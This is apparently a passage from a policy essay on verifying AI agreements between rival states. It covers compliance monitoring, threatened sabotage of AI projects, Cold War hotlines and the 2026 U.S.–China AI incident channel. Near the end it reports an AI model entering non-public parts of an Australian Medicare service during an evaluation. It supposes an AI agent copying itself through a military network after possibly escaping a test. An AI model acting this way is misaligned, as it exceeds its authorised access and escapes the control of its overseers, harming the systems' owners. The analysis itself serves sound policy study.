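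Whether the demands and fears keep growing depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose a state withholds 10 per cent of the data, its rival demands more access, and the state then withholds another 5 per cent. If each further amount withheld is half the previous one, the total levels off at 20 per cent and a deal may survive, but no deal can survive if each amount is larger than the last. Daley does not estimate how strong the reactions would be. The United States broke out of a similar cycle in the INF talks by asking for less access.

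Daley's remedy, which he calls "filterability", is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The monitored state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, without having to trust the inspectors. The American sensor at the Votkinsk missile plant worked on a similar principle.

In the example of the declared run, the monitor mainly needs to know whether the company has used more than 10 million chip-hours that it did not declare. A monthly yes-or-no answer would give a rival only 12 pieces of information a year, while an hourly record of chip use would give it 8,760 and would probably show when runs started and crashed. But a secret run that took 20 days could be over before the monthly answer arrived, and the owner could already have copied the model. A device that monitored continuously and reported only violations would avoid this delay, but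 both governments would have to trust it.

Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Safeguards also could not control what intelligence agencies learn in other ways. His remedy seems most useful for declared data centres, where the two sides can agree in advance on what to measure. It is much less useful if the monitor suspects a hidden site, because inspectors would have to look around before they knew what to filter out.

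### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to stop dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, rather than by simply promising to stop. Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, or risked losing control of such a system, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They could start with spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil the training, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, they could use missiles.

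They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because nobody can protect a large above-ground data centre from modern missiles and most AI companies are easy to spy on. They also think that burying the data centres would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The threat of sabotage works only if each government knows that a project exists, where its chips are, whether it is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial service, and how close it is to success. After a covert attack, the government also has to know whether the attack worked. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to come before the owner finishes the model and copies it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the arrangement would be stable only while states could clearly see and sabotage each other's projects. They think both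 conditions probably hold while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but may not last.

It is unclear what would justify an attack, because AI improves in small steps, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, with perhaps 10,000 copies of a model working on its successor. They distinguish this from research in which AI merely assists, although assisted research could gradually become fully automated. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of step, but they also list defining such thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no neat solution. A ban on burying data centres would be fairly easy to check, but a ban on automated research would be much harder, because copies of a model designing its successor could use the same chips and cooling towers as copies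 answering customers.

Hidden projects are a related difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, and that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it was complying. This form of filterability would face Vaynman's objection that the host has to trust software it may not understand. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to improve their security so that terrorists can't steal their models. As Barnett and Scher point out, this security would have to stop terrorists while still letting rival governments get in. That balance would be hard to strike, and an AI company has no reason to aim for it.

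The most serious danger is that a state attacks a harmless project by mistake. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from a rival's successful bid for dominance at 100, and thinks sabotage would certainly prevent it. If it rates the harm from a missile strike at 40 because of the risk of war, the strike makes sense only if it thinks the project is more than 40 per cent likely to be such a bid. If it rates the harm from a covert cyberattack at only 2, the attack makes sense at any likelihood above 2 per cent, even when the project is very probably harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks so that they can avoid missile strikes. That would make each attack less destructive, but could make mistaken attacks much more common.

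Their best answer is that openness would protect harmless projects. If inspections reduced a government's suspicion from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, even the cheap cyberattack would no longer be worthwhile. They also suggest building data centres far from cities to limit casualties from an attack. But governments that could inspect each other's data centres this well could probably also verify an agreement like Daley's, which would not require anyone to threaten an attack. The threat of sabotage is a poor substitute for such inspections, though it might help bring them about.

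A covert attack also deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often give unpredictable results, which would help a saboteur escape notice. This unpredictability could also make an ordinary failure look like sabotage. If an important run failed during a crisis, its owners might be unable to tell whether a rival had attacked it.

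## Hotlines and advance notice: from the Cold War to the U.S.–China AI channel

A government that suspects sabotage after its most important training run fails can at least ask its rival. Since the early 1960s, rivals have set up ways to ask such questions and to answer some of them in advance. These arrangements let governments explain events, such as why a missile was rising or why aircraft had taken off, without having to reveal how well a weapon worked.

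Advance notice is usually better evidence of peaceful intent than an explanation afterwards. A state that announces a missile test a day early gives its rival time to go on alert, which a surprise attacker would want to avoid, so the notice is modest evidence that the launch is only a test. An attacker would lose almost nothing by sending an excuse after the launch.

Suppose a radar detects a single missile, and 1 per cent of such detections are attacks. The rival announces 95 per cent of its tests, but would announce an attack disguised as a test only 5 per cent of the time. If the launch matches a notice, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 1,900. If there was no notice, it rises to 16 per cent. Once notices are routine, a launch without one is alarming, so a notice that fails to arrive could be more dangerous than having no notice system.

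### Four Cold War agreements

| Agreement | What each side communicates | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Written messages between leaders on any subject | Only by comparing the message with what its own forces see |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Signals about ships' manoeuvres, and a few days' notice of dangerous activities | Crews watch each other directly, and the navies meet every year to discuss complaints |
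| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Observers attend larger exercises, and a host must admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request |
| Launch notices, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile's launch date, launch area and impact area | Satellites and radar detect the launch |

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from Khrushchev proposing a settlement. A tougher message arrived before Washington had drafted its reply. The hotline that opened the following August carried only text, because the two governments thought speech was easier to misinterpret. They encrypted the messages with random keys that each side delivered through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive codes to the other.

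The best evidence that the hotline helped comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the U.S. Navy launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could see whether the flights matched this explanation. The message spared the Soviet Union from having to guess the aircraft's purpose, though it might have stayed calm anyway.

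The two governments took eight years to agree on when to use the hotline. In 1971 they promised to warn each other at once about any nuclear weapons incident that might make war more likely, whether it was accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained". Including "unexplained" incidents was useful because a government did not have to finish investigating before sending a warning.

The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 by the early 1980s. Better relations in the early 1970s probably contributed,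 but the navies continued their yearly meetings after relations worsened. The agreement did little to regulate submerged submarines, which suited the U.S. Navy because it was secretly following Soviet ones. It also could not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

The Stockholm rules covered 35 countries and were the easiest of the four to check on the ground. American inspectors visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987 and found nothing that contradicted the notice. However, a loophole let states wait until an exercise began to announce it if the troops taking part had not been told in advance. Later versions kept this exception, and Russia held a large snap exercise in February 2014 as it was seizing Crimea.

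Russia said it would keep sending launch notices even after it suspended New START in 2023. The best-known failure of advance notice came in January 1995, with the launch of a Norwegian research rocket that the 1988 agreement did not cover. Norway had accurately notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Experts disagree about how dangerous this was.

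### Able Archer and the limits of notice

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Relations with the Soviet Union were already terrible. It had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet intelligence officers had spent more than two years looking for signs of a Western first strike.

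During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and crews prepared some aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, the U.S. Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. A secret 1990 review by a presidential intelligence board, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" without knowing it. Nate Jones, who campaigned for the review's release and wrote a book on the exercise, also thinks the danger was real. In his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that Soviet intelligence had followed these exercises for years and understood what it was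 seeing. American intelligence agencies had similarly judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war.

There is good evidence for the alert, but little that anyone in Moscow seriously considered striking first. A commander who was 99 per cent sure he was watching an exercise might still have prepared his aircraft, so the alert does not show that he expected an attack. Miles is probably right that war was not close. But Perroots did not know what the Soviet preparations meant, and if he had recommended a matching alert, Soviet commanders would have had more reason to be afraid.

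Advance notice would not have solved this problem. The Stockholm rules came three years later and based the notice requirement on numbers of troops and tanks, but a headquarters exercise needs few of either. Moscow also already knew that Able Archer took place every autumn. Its intelligence officers were looking for a real attack under cover of an exercise, as when the Soviet Union had used manoeuvres to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Notice of an exercise does little to remove that fear.

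### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side learned something about the other's policy from the statement, but neither could verify it. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman of SIPRI calls the statement an important point of convergence, even though both countries have shown signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Such integration is compatible with the commitment, because a human can still make the final decision using warnings and options that software has produced.

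The 2026 agreement began on 20 September, when Scott Bessent, the U.S. treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, Trump and Xi had met in Washington, and their governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

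Their announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are similar but not identical.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Its status in September | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
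| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text did not use the term. The wording may only reflect Trump's taste, since his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an official who took the term literally could think the channel was only for the most advanced systems, and so not report a dangerous failure by an ordinary one.

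The two governments also describe the agenda differently. Bessent wants to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither topic appears in China's public summary. In its account of the September summit, China did say that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should prevent its misuse.

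### Did the November exchange happen?

The September announcements left almost everything practical for November. A person close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a shortage of time, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television. It listed what the two sides still had to settle:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
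- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly;
- what information it must share;
- what happens if it fails to report.

The commentary also argued that reporting is useful outside crises, because governments cannot learn how the risks are changing unless they keep a record of past cases.

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he hoped to work with China on a warning channel and on standards for testing large models. He planned to raise both during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported. A week later the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, and EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

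Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asked for more communication about AI's security risks and Trump asked for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account does not mention a session of the dialogue or any procedures for the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but the Chinese account does not mention one, and without details it is hard to know what such guardrails would be. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration that day. Its text, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the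 declaration has no timetable.

On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. Officials may have met in Shenzhen or elsewhere without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that they did, or that they settled the threshold, staffing or procedures.

Mutual distrust may have slowed them. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, and a China Daily editorial of 12 November accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel is still possible, since it would not regulate anything. Ng (2026),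 in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees the dialogue and the channel as voluntary confidence-building measures and argues that people should not judge them as arms control. They would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they come with no verification or enforcement. (Erica Lonergan is cited as Borghard in the cyber studies by Borghard and Lonergan.)

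Some strategists would dispute the label. Schelling, one of several people who proposed the hotline, counted better communication between enemies as part of arms control. Lonergan's distinction is still useful because it sets a fair standard for the channel. If the channel carries a true warning in time, it has worked, even if both countries build more powerful models the next day.

Both governments have reasons to want this much. Lonergan notes that each sees AI as central to its rivalry with the other, and that China officially warned in 2021 that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. China's leaders also worry that AI could threaten their rule, so the two governments may have different incidents in mind.

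Rapid progress in AI may be less of an obstacle to an agreement than it seems. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command than for cyber operations, where an attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available.

### An AI agent in a military network

Suppose Chinese defenders find an AI agent copying itself through a naval supply network. Its traffic leads to rented servers in the United States, and it behaves like an American company's model. The U.S. military might have sent it, it might have escaped from a company's test, or a criminal or a third country might be running a stolen copy.

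A company's test could realistically cause an incident that one government needs to warn the other about. According to EconoTimes, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. A channel between Washington and Beijing could carry such a warning only as quickly as companies report incidents to Washington.

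Washington could tell Beijing that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents to carry such messages, according to AsiaOne. The message would show that the American government knew about the agent and was willing to discuss it. If Washington also named the servers and said when the agent started, Chinese defenders could compare these details with their own records.

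Beijing would still not know whether somebody had ordered the intrusion, because a government that had ordered it could send the same message. Even shutting down the agent at a promised time would be ambiguous. It would limit the damage but also prove that the Americans could control the agent, as Beijing suspected.

Suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an ordered attack are equally likely. If Washington would claim an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents and 70 per cent of ordered attacks, the claim should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 56 per cent.

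Suppose the two governments have agreed in advance that the sender must supply, within six hours, the information needed to find and remove every copy of the agent. A government that had ordered the attack would lose its access by complying. If Washington would supply the information in 60 per cent of real accidents but only 10 per cent of ordered attacks, receiving it raises the probability that the incident was an accident to 86 per cent.

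| What Beijing receives | Chance that the intrusion was an accident |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A claim that it was an accident | 56% |
| The agreed information, on time | 86% |
| No agreed information by the deadline | 31% |

The last row is a reason not to make the deadline too short. An honest government might miss it because the company was still investigating, and the delay would look like guilt. An agreement could allow a provisional message, as the 1971 promise about "unexplained" nuclear incidents did, and let the government send the technical details later.

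Exchanging details would also reveal secrets. The American information might expose a software flaw that U.S. agencies were using elsewhere, and any Chinese reply would show how much the defenders had noticed. Washington could also hand over one agent and keep a second hidden. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. That would be safer for the sender but might not convince anyone in a case like this one.

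Other parts of an agreement would be less sensitive. The two governments could name offices staffed around the clock, test the line every day as Washington and Moscow did, and rehearse a few invented incidents. They could also promise to keep their automated defences from striking back while the first messages were going through. Jiang fears that one side's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side could mistake this response for an attack and retaliate before it knew what had happened.

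It is hard to decide which office should answer. China handles AI in its foreign ministry's arms control department, while several agencies share responsibility in Washington. The channel came out of talks led by the U.S. treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier for economic affairs. But an alert about a naval network would have to reach military commanders quickly, and Norway's notice failed at a similar step in 1995.

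### The expert proposals

Jiang's hotline is one of several ideas from a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. He and Melanie Sisson of Brookings set them out in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the September summit. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

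Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, and neither could verify that the other was obeying them, but the proposals could still make the channel more useful. If both countries had promised that no machine may start an attack on nuclear command, an agent found in such a system would mean either a malfunction or a broken promise, and Beijing or Washington could ask which it was. Without such a rule, the other side could say that its software had behaved as intended without explaining what it had intended.

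### Rivals that do not answer, or lie

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of hotlines with China because Beijing has ignored one before. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from American officials. According to AsiaOne, Freeman explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

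This is a serious problem for an AI channel because, in the British tests, an AI model took over a simulated company network within hours. An agreement could allow junior officials to confirm receipt and say that an investigation had begun, without committing their leaders to anything. It is uncertain whether Beijing would give its officials that authority. China was also the accused party in the balloon incident, and it might answer faster when it needed an explanation from Washington.

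A hotline can go unused without having failed. By November 2022 the United States and Russia had reportedly used the military line they set up for the war in Ukraine only once. They did not use it when a Ukrainian missile landed in Poland that month, and the incident passed without escalation.

A rival may also answer with a lie. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops in. Carter called this false, since Soviet forces had killed the president who had supposedly invited them. He recognized the lie because he could check it against what had happened in Kabul.

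Deception is more dangerous if the receiver wants to believe the message or cannot check it. In early 2022 Russia said its forces around Ukraine were taking part in exercises. American satellites and intelligence pointed to an invasion, but several European governments doubted it would happen. An AI channel would be more vulnerable to this kind of lie, because no satellite can show who gave an agent its instructions. Defenders who receive a reassuring message about an agent should therefore keep removing it from their networks while they wait for evidence, since removal does no harm if the message is true.
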